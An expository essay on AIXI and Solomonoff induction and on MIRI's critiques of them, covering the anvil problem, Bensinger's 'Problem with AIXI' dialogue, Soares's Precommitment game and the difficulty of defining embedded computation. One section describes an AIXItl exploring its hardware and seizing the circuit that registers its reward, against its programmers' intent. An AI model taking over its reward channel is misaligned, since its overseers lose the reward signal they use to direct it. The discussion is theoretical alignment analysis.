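# Naturalized Induction and Ontological Crises as Problems Defined Against AIXI

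## What do Solomonoff induction and AIXI assume about an agent and its world?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It combines a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 with the ordinary theory of planning under uncertainty. It describes what an agent would do if it had unlimited computing power and knew nothing about its surroundings except that some program generates them. Nobody can run AIXI, but it serves as a reference point. Writers in AI alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have often focused on what it leaves out. AIXI is separate from its world and receives its goal as a signal through its senses, whereas a real machine is part of the world it has to learn about, and its designers usually care about that world more than about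 the signal.

### Predicting a sequence

Solomonoff's setting consists of an agent and an environment. Each turn, the environment emits one bit, and before seeing it the agent states a probability that the bit will be 1. Solomonoff described a method for predicting these bits well, but the problem it solves has to be inferred from the method. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) separates the problem from the method. He points out that defining "predicts well" requires choosing which environments count, how to score an agent on each one, and how much weight each gets in the total score.

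The environments in Solomonoff induction are all the computable ones, meaning every Turing machine (the standard idealisation of a computer program) that writes bits on a tape and never goes back. An agent that gave probability p to the bit that actually came scores log p, which is 0 if the agent was certain of that bit and falls without limit as p approaches 0. Each environment has weight 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the number of bits needed to specify it to some fixed universal machine, so each extra bit halves the weight. Soares motivates this weighting by pointing out that there are 2^N possible explanations N bits long, so any particular long explanation has to receive less weight than a short one. An agent's total score is the sum, over all environments, of weight times score.

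Solomonoff induction answers this problem. It keeps every program whose output matches the bits so far and predicts by a weighted vote of those programs. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only three programs exist and that the environment emits 1, 0, 1, 1.

| Program prints | Length | Weight | Share at start | Share after 1, 0 | Share after 1, 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111… | 3 bits | 1/8 | 8/13 | 0 | 0 |
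| 1010… | 4 bits | 1/16 | 4/13 | 4/5 | 0 |
| 10111011… | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/13 | 1/5 | 1 |

All three programs print 1 first, so the first bit does not distinguish between them. The vote then gives probability 8/13 to a second 1. The second bit is 0, which eliminates the all-ones program. The remaining two programs print the same third bit but different fourth bits, and the vote gives probability 4/5 to the fourth bit being 0. It is 1, which leaves only the longest program. The preference for short programs determines the predictions while several programs still fit the data, but a program that prints a wrong bit is eliminated however short it is.

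In the example, the predictor gave the four bits a joint probability of 5/13 × 1/5 = 1/13, which is exactly the right program's initial weight. That is a loss of about 3.7 bits on the logarithmic score, whereas someone who knew the right program would have lost nothing. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves the general bound that on any sequence, however long, a mixture's extra loss relative to one of its members never exceeds minus the logarithm of that member's initial weight. The bound holds because the mixture dominates each of its members, meaning that it gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the member gives it. A weighted mixture has this property because it contains its members.

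Because the mixture includes all programs, the environment may also be random, as long as a program can compute its probabilities. Hutter (2003) states Solomonoff's convergence result in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The expected squared differences between predicted and true probabilities, summed over the infinite future, total at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment, plus a constant. Because this total is finite, the differences shrink to zero.

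All of this holds only if the true environment is in the mixture. Learning theorists call a problem that meets this condition realizable, and the set of environments with positive weight the hypothesis class. Sterkenburg questions whether the condition is harmless, even though the class here is very large, because calling the method universal then commits one to the view that nature produces only computable patterns, "a stance that is hard to evaluate".

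### Adding actions and rewards

Hutter gives the agent a way to act. In turn k it sends an action aₖ to the environment and gets back a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. Soares's three choices carry over with small changes. An environment is now a program that takes the list of actions so far and prints the next percept. The weights stay the same. An agent now scores well in an environment to the extent that it collects reward there.

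AIXI chooses its action in turn k by this rule, with m as the last turn it plans for:

aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[eₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ[q] 2^−ℓ(q)

The square brackets show what each operation ranges over. The final sum ranges over every program q that outputs the percepts e₁ … eₘ when given the actions a₁ … aₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The sum over q uses Solomonoff's weighting again. It excludes programs that would have printed a different past and adds up the weights of the others to give the plausibility of one imagined future. The bracket before it holds the reward that this future would bring. To the left of the bracket, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each max assumes that the agent, having seen them, will take the best action then available. A chess program searches a game tree in the same way, but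 here chance replaces the opponent. (Soares's shorter description, in which AIXI compares fixed sequences of actions, leaves out the fact that later actions depend on later percepts.) The outermost arg max picks the next action. AIXI performs it, receives a real percept, and starts the calculation again. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI more briefly as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, where a policy is a rule that maps histories to actions.

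AIXI treats its action as a free input to each environment program. The agent can set the action to anything, and no part of the program produces it. For example, suppose AIXI has one turn left and two candidate environments. A 4-bit program gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0, and a 6-bit program does the reverse. Weighting each program by 2^-length gives action 1 a value of 1/16 and action 0 a value of 1/64, so AIXI chooses action 1. To compare these values, it has to run both programs on both actions, including the one it won't take.

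The first important assumption is that the agent and its environment are separate. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) specifies that an environment assigns no probability to the agent's actions, so it is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines that share a tape for actions and a tape for percepts. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. The environment can therefore affect the agent only by writing on the percept tape. It cannot slow, damage, or rewrite the agent's computation.

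Such an agent is usually called Cartesian, or dualistic, after Descartes's separation of mind from body. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. They locate the dualism in AIXI's fixed policy. AIXI's actions respond to its percepts, but nothing in the environment can overwrite the rule that produces those actions.

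The second assumption is that value is the sum of rewards received. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, adopt a reward channel because it is the simplest way to tell an agent what to do without assuming that it understands language. The goal is always more reward, but environments differ in what they reward. However, the formula uses only the output of each candidate program, so two programs that print the same percepts are interchangeable to AIXI, whatever worlds they might describe. The calculation does not refer to diamonds, people, or any other objects a designer might care about.

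The same two assumptions are built into the standard measure of how good such agents are. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ[μ] 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

where μ ranges over computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ (the length of its shortest program), and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. The measure prizes breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions paid off scores higher. AIXI has the highest possible score. That is no independent evidence in its favour, since Legg and Hutter explain that the measure descends from an ordering of agents which Hutter constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. Soares uses a close variant of the same sum as the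 formal statement of the problem that AIXI solves. Anyone who thinks AIXI solves the wrong problem has to quarrel with this sum, and offer another.

### How far AIXI is from computable

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the big crux is that neither AIXI nor the intelligence measure is computable. But incomputability comes in degrees, and the later results depend on them.

A function is computable if a program can calculate its value to any requested precision and then stop. It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that converge to the value and never decrease. Solomonoff's mixture is lower semicomputable because one can run all programs side by side and add 2^−ℓ to a running total whenever a program of length ℓ prints the string in question. The total rises towards the true value, but one cannot tell how far away it still is. A function is limit computable if a program's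 estimates converge to its value, even if they rise and fall on the way. Leike and Hutter describe this as having an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any point to get a provisional answer of unknown accuracy. They argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary machine cannot approximate anything beyond that level.

A semimeasure is like a probability measure, except that the probabilities of a string's possible continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string itself. The theory allows this shortfall because a program may print three bits and then run forever without printing a fourth, and no general test can rule out all such programs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to interpret the missing probability, as a real chance that the sequence ends or as a defect of the predictor.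 How the missing probability is treated can change what an agent does. Hutter's original value function for an unlimited future counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Leike and Hutter construct an environment where one action gives a reward of 1 and then everything stops, while the other gives a tiny reward and the world continues without further reward. An agent that uses the original definition chooses the tiny reward.

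Solomonoff's predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class because that class admits semimeasures, and the mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Leike and Hutter show with a short argument that AIXI does not belong to its own hypothesis class.

No program can compute AIXI's choices. If one could, someone could write an environment that runs the program alongside the agent, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program does, and gives a reward of 1 every turn from the first departure onwards. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. In this environment, AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own course of action correctly, and their expected value falls towards 0 as long as it matches the program. The value of departing never falls below w, because the environment that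 would reward it keeps at least that weight. AIXI must therefore eventually depart from the program, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices.

AIXI's policy is not lower semicomputable either, so no program can approximate its choices from below. With finitely many actions and a definite choice in each situation, a lower semicomputable policy would also be computable, because one could wait until the estimate for one action passed one half and conclude that the policy chooses it. AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any environment in its class, all of which are lower semicomputable. The extra difficulty comes from choosing between actions, since AIXI has to compare values that it can only approximate and may have to settle whether two of them are exactly equal. For the original infinite-future definition and some choices of universal machine, Leike and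 Hutter show that AIXI is not even limit computable. They recover limit computability by accepting actions within a small margin of the best and by counting rewards from histories that end. Even so, AIXI's hypotheses do not include a program that reproduces its exact behaviour as one component of a simulated world.

AIXItl is Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI. It searches for policies that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per turn. Along with its action, each candidate must output an estimate of its expected reward, and there must be a formal proof, of bounded length, that this estimate is never too high. Every turn, AIXItl runs all the candidates and performs the action of the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any candidate within the limits when policies are ranked by these estimates. Its running time is of order t · 2^l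 per turn, after an even longer search for the proofs. The limits apply only to policies, and the estimates still refer to the full mixture over environments, so Soares is imprecise when he cites AIXItl as an example of a predictor that considers only small environments. AIXItl itself needs far more than t steps per turn, so it is not in the set of programs it searches. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one of the more practical approximations learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules.

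The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, turned the two assumptions into two research problems. Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains and computes it, so that its actions are no longer inputs from outside. The problem of ontological crises arises when an agent has a goal that refers to things in the world, then replaces its description of what the world consists of. Peter de Blanc wrote about this second problem in a 2011 paper for the institute, which was then called the Singularity Institute.

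## What was said to go wrong when AIXI is part of its world?

Before anyone tried to state naturalized induction formally, people at MIRI argued that it was a problem by imagining AIXI running on a physical machine and describing the mistakes it would make. The oldest of these arguments is the anvil problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made it in a 2008 blog comment, and Fox later wrote an entry on it, *Anvil Problem*, for an online reference work. Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He reasoned that neither can represent an outside event changing its own computation.

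The complaint comes from the maxima in AIXI's formula, which continue to the last turn, m, whatever happens to the hardware before then. *Anvil Problem* explains that the definition assumes the maximizing action will always be chosen, even if the machine choosing it has predictably been smashed.

That alone doesn't show that AIXI would drop the anvil. AIXI has no curiosity for its own sake, and it runs an experiment only if doing so raises its expected reward under its mixture of environments. So the argument also depends on there being some hypothesis under which dropping the anvil brings more reward, with enough weight to outweigh the rest. Yudkowsky assumed that there would be one.

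### Three signs of Cartesianism

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) treated the anvil problem as one symptom of a deeper fault and named three signs of that fault: immortalism, preference solipsism and a lack of self-improvement.

Immortalism is the anvil problem described as a fault in AIXI's beliefs. AIXI predicts percepts, so it can predict what it will see after the anvil lands but can't represent a world in which it no longer exists. An obvious repair is to let the candidate programs halt, so that one of them could stop at the moment of impact. Bensinger answered that a halting instruction makes a program longer, and nothing in AIXI's experience so far justifies the extra bits. If the halting program is 10 bits longer than one that prints the same history and then continues, AIXI treats it as about a thousand times less likely. Both programs match every percept AIXI has received,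 so no evidence can change that ratio until the anvil has fallen.

Cole Wyeth, in a much later comment on Bensinger's dialogue, pointed out that standard AIXI allows for endings, because some of its programs stop printing. If immortalism means that death is absent from AIXI's hypotheses, it is false of that version. It was closer to the truth for Hutter's original value function, which ignored endings. The weaker claim that AIXI will always find death very unlikely depends on a comparison of program lengths that nobody in the debate carried out. Even a small probability of death might be enough to keep AIXI from dropping the anvil. If AIXI expects 5,000 units of future reward and sees one chance in a thousand of losing them all, dropping the anvil loses it 5 units on average, so it would do so only if it expected to gain more than that.

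Preference solipsism means caring only about one's own inputs. Suppose an AIXItl explores its hardware and finds the circuit that registers reward. The circuit's state predicts AIXItl's reward as well as the programmers' approval does when the two agree, and better when they differ. AIXItl then gets the most reward by taking over the circuit. Bensinger conceded that this is no mistake by AIXItl's own standard, but it is a problem for people who hoped to use reward to achieve something else.

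Few of his readers disputed this, but several doubted that it had anything to do with dualism. The commenter V_V called it a general problem of agents that learn from reward. Another commenter, jimrandomh, agreed that a goal defined on a sensory channel is hopeless, but saw no reason why a Solomonoff-style agent must have such a goal. He thought the goal could refer to the agent's model of the world instead, and the agent could then find itself in that model. The hard problem of writing down the right goal would remain. Alex Mennen had already described a variant of AIXI along these lines. One could therefore fully accept this objection to the reward signal and still keep Solomonoff induction.

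The problem called lack of self-improvement concerns how AIXI understands its own hardware. AIXI may discover a computer between its camera and its motors and learn a lot about it. But it will not treat the computer as the source of its choices, because in its formula the choices come from outside every hypothesis. Bensinger inferred that AIXI would see no point in upgrades that improve its reasoning, and no special danger in taking the computer apart for spare parts.

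### Repairs by training

Much of the dialogue consists of repairs suggested by Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI. She first proposes that people teach AIXI by lowering its reward a little when it starts to lift an anvil or wanders towards a volcano. It would then learn to stay away from such things without having a concept of death.

Bensinger answered that such training could fail in several ways. It teaches AIXI to predict what its trainers will punish, and the trainers may miss some dangers. AIXI may also suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and accept some small punishments to find out. It can notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, and test what happens when nobody is there. And if the forbidden act is tampering with its own memory, successful tampering may erase the lesson.

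Xia then proposes adding a symbol for death to the alphabet and removing every hypothesis in which anything follows it. Bensinger objects that a predictor that has only seen 0s and 1s is unlikely to expect a 2. Xia replies that a Solomonoff inductor might well continue the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 with 2, 0, 0, 0. Bensinger accepts the example but argues that the complicated series of percepts AIXI has received by the time it reaches the cliff does not resemble a countdown.

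Her best argument, which comes late, is that any naturalized reasoner people could build would be a program, and AIXI's mixture contains all programs. If that reasoner predicts better, AIXI will come to rely on it. Bensinger replied that for every such program, there are shorter ones that match its record so far but make wrong predictions about the agent's destruction.

The commenter Cyan disputed this claim more persistently than any other. Cyan argued that the wrong programs should be longer, because a program that exempts the computer under the anvil from physics needs extra bits to specify the exemption, while a program that applies the same physics everywhere does not. The commenter itaibn0 replied that every hypothesis AIXI takes seriously already has to single out that piece of the world, since that is where the percepts and actions are. Cyan thought this kind of special status was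 harmless because AIXI can learn it from data. Fixing a universal machine and a history would settle the disagreement, but neither side did so, and different choices might well give different answers.

### What AIXI could learn about its body

Three AIXI researchers commented on Bensinger's drafts, and he published their remarks anonymously. One found the dialogue far more thoughtful than the usual criticism of AIXI but said it badly needed tidying. Another wrote a detailed rebuttal, which starts from an AIXI running on a "fantastic chip" inside a robot that receives rewards by radio.

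This specialist saw no real difference between percepts that stop and percepts that stay black forever with the lowest possible reward. A computable environment can produce the endless black percepts, so AIXI has always had a hypothesis that can represent its death. AIXI may not know what an anvil does before the first one falls, but the same is true of any learner, including a human. AIXI also doesn't need to understand its own algorithm to learn how its actions affect its percepts.

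The specialist answers the worry about tampering with an example. Suppose something interferes with the chip so that, from turn 718 onwards, action a₁ has the effect a₂ used to have. AIXI believes it chose a₁ but sees the wrong arm move. An environment that swaps two actions from turn 718 is another computable environment, so AIXI can learn that it is in one. The same holds for any computable scrambling of its actions or percepts, and an incomputable scrambling would defeat every computable agent too. A chip that already computes AIXI doesn't need upgrades, and AIXI could still improve the rest of the robot.

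The specialist conceded more about reward-seizing. Designers could punish AIXI's early attempts, as parents do, and AIXI would be easier to manage than a teenager because it explores only as much as it has reason to. But the specialist granted that this might still be very hard to keep up for long in practice.

V_V extended the point about tampering by noting that AIXI's hypotheses include programs that ignore its actions after a certain turn and let a subroutine act in its place. In these programs, damaging the subroutine lowers later rewards. Mennen accepted that these hypotheses exist but doubted that AIXI would find them likely in time, since it has to decide whether to modify itself before it has seen any results.

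V_V and Mennen agreed that no agent can be optimal in every environment when some mistakes can't be undone, because one environment can punish an action forever and another can punish the agent forever for not taking it. Cyan made the same point about children, who would injure themselves badly if their parents did not watch them. Bensinger replied that lack of data is supposed to be AIXI's only source of error, but that it also starts with a bad prior, which more data would not correct. The anvil example can't show which explanation is right, because an ignorant agent and a Cartesian one would both drop the anvil.

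Cyan made a more general argument against any claim that humans can learn facts about their embodiment that Solomonoff induction cannot. If human learning is computable, some program in the mixture learns whatever humans learn, so the claim that the mixture can never catch up would seem to imply that human learning is not computable.

To test this, Cyan imagined a robot whose processor is a box labelled "Solomonoff Magic", and a candidate program that simulates the whole room, including the robot. Cyan noticed that the simulated physics carries signals only as far as the wire going into the box. The program has to take AIXI's action as given, so it sets the voltage on the wire coming out according to whichever action AIXI is considering. Even if the physics is accurate, the simulated chain of causes never passes through the box. Cyan called this the Cartesian boundary and conceded the point,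 but later had doubts again after reading Hutter's definition more closely.

I think the general argument also proves less than it seems to, for a reason that Cyan did not give.

Solomonoff's guarantee covers only the percepts the agent actually receives. An agent that has never dropped an anvil on itself has no percepts of the aftermath, so its mixture can predict everything it sees and still be wrong about what would happen if it dropped one, which it needs to know to decide whether to do so.

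Other commenters on Bensinger's dialogue suggested ways for AIXI to get relevant evidence safely. Itaibn0 imagined one AIXI spread over machines in several cities. When one machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act in that city, and it can extrapolate to losing all of them. Dankane imagined that AIXI finds a computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. It could change BRAIN slightly at a harmless moment, see that its actions come out differently, and conclude that it affects the world only through BRAIN. Bensinger replied that BRAIN would still be only a tool to AIXI. People watch others die or suffer brain damage and conclude that the same could happen to them, but AIXI cannot make that inference because it does not count itself among the things it observes. Dankane's argument works even if BRAIN is only a tool, though, because an agent that expects to lose all influence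 over its rewards if BRAIN breaks has a reason to keep anvils away from it.

### Human dualists and pain

Wyeth reported that Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. In Hutter's view, an agent with a camera can watch itself act, as people see their own hand when they write, and so build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces the action bits. Hutter also pointed out that people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine.

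The rejoinder is that those people could feel pain, so they learned to avoid injury whatever they believed about the soul. People born without a sense of pain do behave rather like the AIXI of the thought experiment. Some poke themselves in the eye to amuse others, jump off roofs to impress friends, or walk on an injured foot until it turns septic. So the human record is evidence that dualists can avoid injury when they have a warning signal such as pain, which AIXI's formula lacks.

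Wyeth noted that engineers could give the robot sensors that lower the reward whenever it risks damage. They would not have to explain to AIXI what its body is, because it could receive the signal first and learn its meaning later. The commenter Peterdjones thought that an imperfect signal would be enough, since pain keeps most humans from suicidal stupidity and a self-destructive AIXI only wastes money. Bensinger answered that pain does not stop people from texting while driving. It works for dangers that evolution has adapted us to or that an engineer has foreseen, and he wanted an agent that could recognise other dangers for itself. Hutter may well be right about a carefully built robot, but its success would be partly due to its builders.

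### The Precommitment game

Soares set his example in Botworld so that nobody had to guess what AIXItl would do. Botworld is a toy world in which robots move on a grid. Each robot's computer is part of the world, so other robots can inspect it. The computer's memory consists of numbered registers, including one that holds the program, one that receives input, and one that holds the robot's next command.

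The game has two cells and lasts five steps. Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The player, who programs Rob, scores the value of everything that robots hold in the left cell at the end. Omega will drop its cargo in step three, but only if Rob has visibly committed itself to dropping its own cargo in the same step. Omega can't simulate a program as large as Rob's might be, so it reads Rob's first eight registers. They must contain the drop command, a short program that issues it, and loops that keep the machine idle before and after. Other code may take over only after that.

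To win, Rob moves right, shows Omega the required registers, drops the $1, picks up the $100 and goes home. Soares published a very small program that does this every time.

If AIXItl is installed in Rob, with its input and output connected to the input and command registers, and plays the game repeatedly with its memory intact, it never wins the $100, however large AIXItl is and however long it trains. AIXItl chooses only what goes into the command register. Its own program stays where it is, so the first eight registers never look the way Omega requires. Soares added that an uncomputable AIXI would fail in the same way, and that in a companion game the clue is the heat from Rob's computation.

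This charge is precise and true. It doesn't depend on assumptions about AIXI's priors or beliefs, since an agent that knew exactly what Omega wanted would also fail if it had the same wiring. Soares agreed that an AIXItl outside Botworld could write a winning program for Rob, but concluded that AIXItl is not superior to every other agent of bounded size and speed once the agents are inside the world. One commenter noted that this slightly overstates Hutter's claim, which was only that AIXItl outranks policies that come with the required proof.

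The natural fix is to connect AIXItl's output to its program registers, so that its actions rewrite its code. After the first step, however, the machine runs whatever program AIXItl wrote, so the theorems about AIXItl no longer apply. AIXItl also wrote that program assuming that AIXItl would choose the next action. Soares remarked that nobody could even be sure the new program would have a model of its environment. He thought that training might produce a variant that wins, but did not know how to do this, or whether anyone could.

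Mennen expected such an agent to wreck itself almost at once, but he blamed its initial ignorance of its world rather than dualism. He argued that any agent that started out equally ignorant would do the same, and that the small winning program succeeds because its author knew the rules. Another commenter proposed a safer way to connect AIXItl to the machine. The machine saves a backup of AIXItl, runs the program that AIXItl has written, in a language where every program eventually stops, and then restores the backup. AIXItl can then rewrite the machine's code and survive, as long as nothing changes the backup. This design still depends on a boundary between agent and world, but the boundary is now around a different part of memory.

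A third objection was that every physical AIXItl needs some device to translate its output into movements, that a bad device would cripple any program, and that humans can't rearrange their neurons on request either. Soares was not persuaded by the comparison with humans because he was asking what an ideal agent should be able to do.

### Zero probability for one's own existence

The remaining objection is about prediction alone. A bounded Solomonoff inductor considers only programs of at most l bits that need at most t steps for each prediction, and it has to run all of them to predict one bit. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, it runs about a million programs for up to a billion steps in total. A program that simulates a world containing this inductor in full detail has to reproduce those billion steps, but the limit is 1,000. The inductor therefore excludes that program, which amounts to giving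 its own existence a probability of zero. No evidence can raise that probability, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence.

Bensinger made this argument about AIXItl and concluded that two identical AIXItls could meet and never fully understand each other. Strictly speaking, the argument fits the limited inductor better, because AIXItl's limits apply only to its policies.

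Soares and Mennen disagreed about whether such a zero does any harm. The argument that it does is that the problem is no longer realizable, so Solomonoff's convergence result does not apply. The argument against is that the hypothesis class still contains rougher models of the same world. For example, a short program can treat the inductor's output as partly random and still predict that the box stops working when an anvil hits it. People also get by with rough models of their own brains. Soares did not press the matter, and said that arguing about this one exclusion was a poor way to decide which prior an agent should have. Settling the question would require an example of a decision that an agent gets wrong using the rough models but would get right with a better prior.

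### Which charges could be true or false?

In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter set out to turn the commonly asserted failures into theorems. The informal versions they started from varied in quality.

| Charge | Concerns | Precise enough to be true or false? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI will drop an anvil on itself | Actions | No. It depends on the universal machine, the history and the rewards, and nobody fixed these. |
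| AIXI has no hypothesis in which it dies | Beliefs | Yes. It is false if the mixture allows percepts to end. |
| AIXI will always find its death very unlikely | Beliefs | Only after someone fixes a machine and a history and compares program lengths. |
| AIXI values nothing but its reward signal | Goals | Yes. It is true by definition. |
| AIXI will seize its reward channel | Actions | Only for a specified environment in which it can. |
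| AIXI will not improve itself | Beliefs and actions | No. Nobody defined an improvement for an agent that is already optimal by its own measure. |
| AIXItl cannot win the Precommitment game | Actions | Yes. It is true of AIXItl with the wiring that Soares described. |
| A limited inductor gives zero probability to an exact model of its own world | Beliefs | Yes, and it is true if no shortcut reproduces the inductor's calculation within the limit. Whether this does harm is a separate question that nobody made precise. |

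## How much of the naturalized induction problem was ever specified?

Solomonoff's prediction problem is to maximize the sum, over all Turing machines, of weight times logarithmic score. In 2015 Soares asked for a problem statement of the same form for an agent that its environment contains and computes. It would need a set of environments, a score and a distribution, but he did not specify them. He was willing to accept uncomputable answers because they would still give a standard for judging practical programs. Bensinger had called evaluating the limits of Solomonoff inductors an essential step towards formally defining naturalized induction, but neither he nor Soares went on to supply the three missing parts.

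### Environments, score and distribution

Solomonoff's set of environments, all Turing machines, no longer works, because almost none of them contains the agent. Soares suggested that the set might depend on the agent, so that an algorithm would face only the machines that embed it, but noted that nobody had managed to define "embed". Even with a definition, two algorithms would face different sets of environments, so their total scores would not be comparable. One might score well only because it can't exist in any world that is hard to predict. An answer would need either a rule for comparing these totals or a common set of worlds in which any algorithm could be placed.

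Soares also wanted the set to contain the real world, without assuming that present-day physics is correct. The Standard Model seems computable to any finite precision, but scientists once thought the world was Newtonian. No definition of the set can guarantee by itself that the real world is in it, since no theorem establishes what the world is made of.

Prediction may not require the true environment to be in the hypothesis class. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents inside their environments, points out that the bound on Solomonoff's extra loss holds whatever produces the data. But if the true environment is outside the class, the agent's beliefs can oscillate forever, its probabilities can be badly calibrated, and it can be wrong about causes it does not observe directly. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions also require the true environment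 to be in the class. So anyone who proposes a set of environments has to say which guarantee it is meant to support.

Solomonoff's logarithmic score is hard to carry over to an agent inside its environment. The score never rises from turn to turn, and it stops changing when the environment emits its last bit. Unlike a predictor outside the environment, one inside it can affect when that happens. Suppose an agent's camera shows 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. An agent that watches them all and gives each outcome probability 1/2 loses 1,000 bits. One that covers the lens and predicts darkness loses very little, and one that drops an anvil on itself after the first toss loses 1 bit. Without changes, the score would reward the behaviour that the anvil problem was a warning about.

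Soares asked whether an agent should score better for building new sensors or for making its surroundings easier to predict, but he did not work out such a case. To answer him, one would have to fix which facts the agent must predict, so that it gains nothing by switching to easier ones, and decide how to count the turns after its destruction. If those facts are about the world rather than the agent's sensor readings, one would also have to locate them in each candidate world, which is the problem of ontology identification.

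Soares wanted a distribution that favours simple worlds, as 2^−ℓ favours short programs. If the possible worlds are not programs, they need some other measure of simplicity, and if there are uncountably many of them, all but countably many must have weight zero. Even if they are programs, a short one can generate an enormous universe, and pointing to one computer in that universe may take more bits than writing down its laws. Solomonoff's programs have to print the agent's percepts, so their length covers both the laws and the agent's location. Anyone defining a distribution for embedded agents would have to decide whether the location adds to the length, and what happens if the universe contains a thousand copies of the agent. Soares expected a good formalization to show how the mere fact that a reasoner exists should affect its beliefs.

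### When does a world contain a program?

Philosophers had already run into the trouble with "embed" while arguing about whether minds are computations. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. The usual idea is that a physical system implements an automaton if some decoding maps the system's states to the automaton's so that whenever the automaton would move from A to B, the system moves from a state that decodes to A to one that decodes to B.

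The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object then implements every finite automaton. He considered an object such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same state twice, because outside radiation and gravity keep changing it. So we can call its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and its states during the other three minutes "B". Under this decoding the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same method works for any other sequence.

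David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam had matched only one run of the automaton. He argued that a real implementation must also do the right thing in states that never come up, and do so reliably. A slightly different breeze would have sent the rock into a state outside the decoding. Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker form of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system at least goes through the automaton's trace. A trace is not enough for scoring a learner, because a rock that matches one run of a learning algorithm would not have learned anything different from different data.

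Chalmers then showed that his own stricter condition is still easy to meet. An object implements every automaton that takes no input if it contains a clock, which runs through a series of distinct states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a new series of states, and one can map these series to all the automaton states that the actual run misses.

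Adding inputs is only of limited help, because an object with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour. Chalmers gives the example of an automaton that laboriously tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. A device that always outputs 0 implements this automaton if it has a dial and a record.

Chalmers's remedy is to make each state of the automaton a list of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of component states. This excludes rocks but, as he acknowledged, still admits some systems it should exclude. One such system has three components, and at every step each component becomes a copy of all three joined together, plus the latest input. Every component then records the whole past, so a decoding exists for any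 three-component automaton. The system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size.

Chalmers could set this case aside because no physical system can grow like that, but Soares can't if his environments are Turing machines, which have unlimited tape. A program that keeps joining strings together is also very short, so a distribution that favours simplicity would give such false embeddings a lot of weight.

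Tightening the definition creates other problems. Requiring separate regions excludes ordinary computers with virtual memory, because they move stored values from place to place. Without that rule, though, the parts can overlap freely, and the definition is as weak as it was before Chalmers added the parts. Requiring the original code to appear somewhere word for word would exclude the same program translated into another language. If every transition has to occur under all circumstances, no machine implements anything, because every chip fails when it gets hot enough.

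Chalmers left open whether to make an exception for extraordinary circumstances. This matters a great deal for naturalized induction, because a definition that requires the agent's computation to continue whatever happens would exclude every world in which an anvil can stop the computation. The theory would again be about an agent that cannot die. A usable definition has to let a world contain a program for a while and then stop containing it.

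### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger described the same gap from the agent's point of view. An agent's evidence comes in some internal format, such as patches of colour, while its theories are about atoms or fields. To test a theory against the evidence, the agent needs a rule that connects the two. Bensinger called such a rule a bridge hypothesis when the agent treats it as uncertain and revises it as evidence comes in.

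He illustrated this with Cai, an imaginary agent that believes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. The tiles are white, grey or black and change according to fixed laws. At each moment Cai sees four patches, one for each neighbouring tile, and each patch is cyan, magenta or yellow. After four moments, two hypotheses fit all sixteen patches. Under the first, each shade of tile always produces the same colour, but the grid's laws are complicated. The second has simpler laws but a more complicated link between shades and colours. The two hypotheses predict different things about what Cai will see next.

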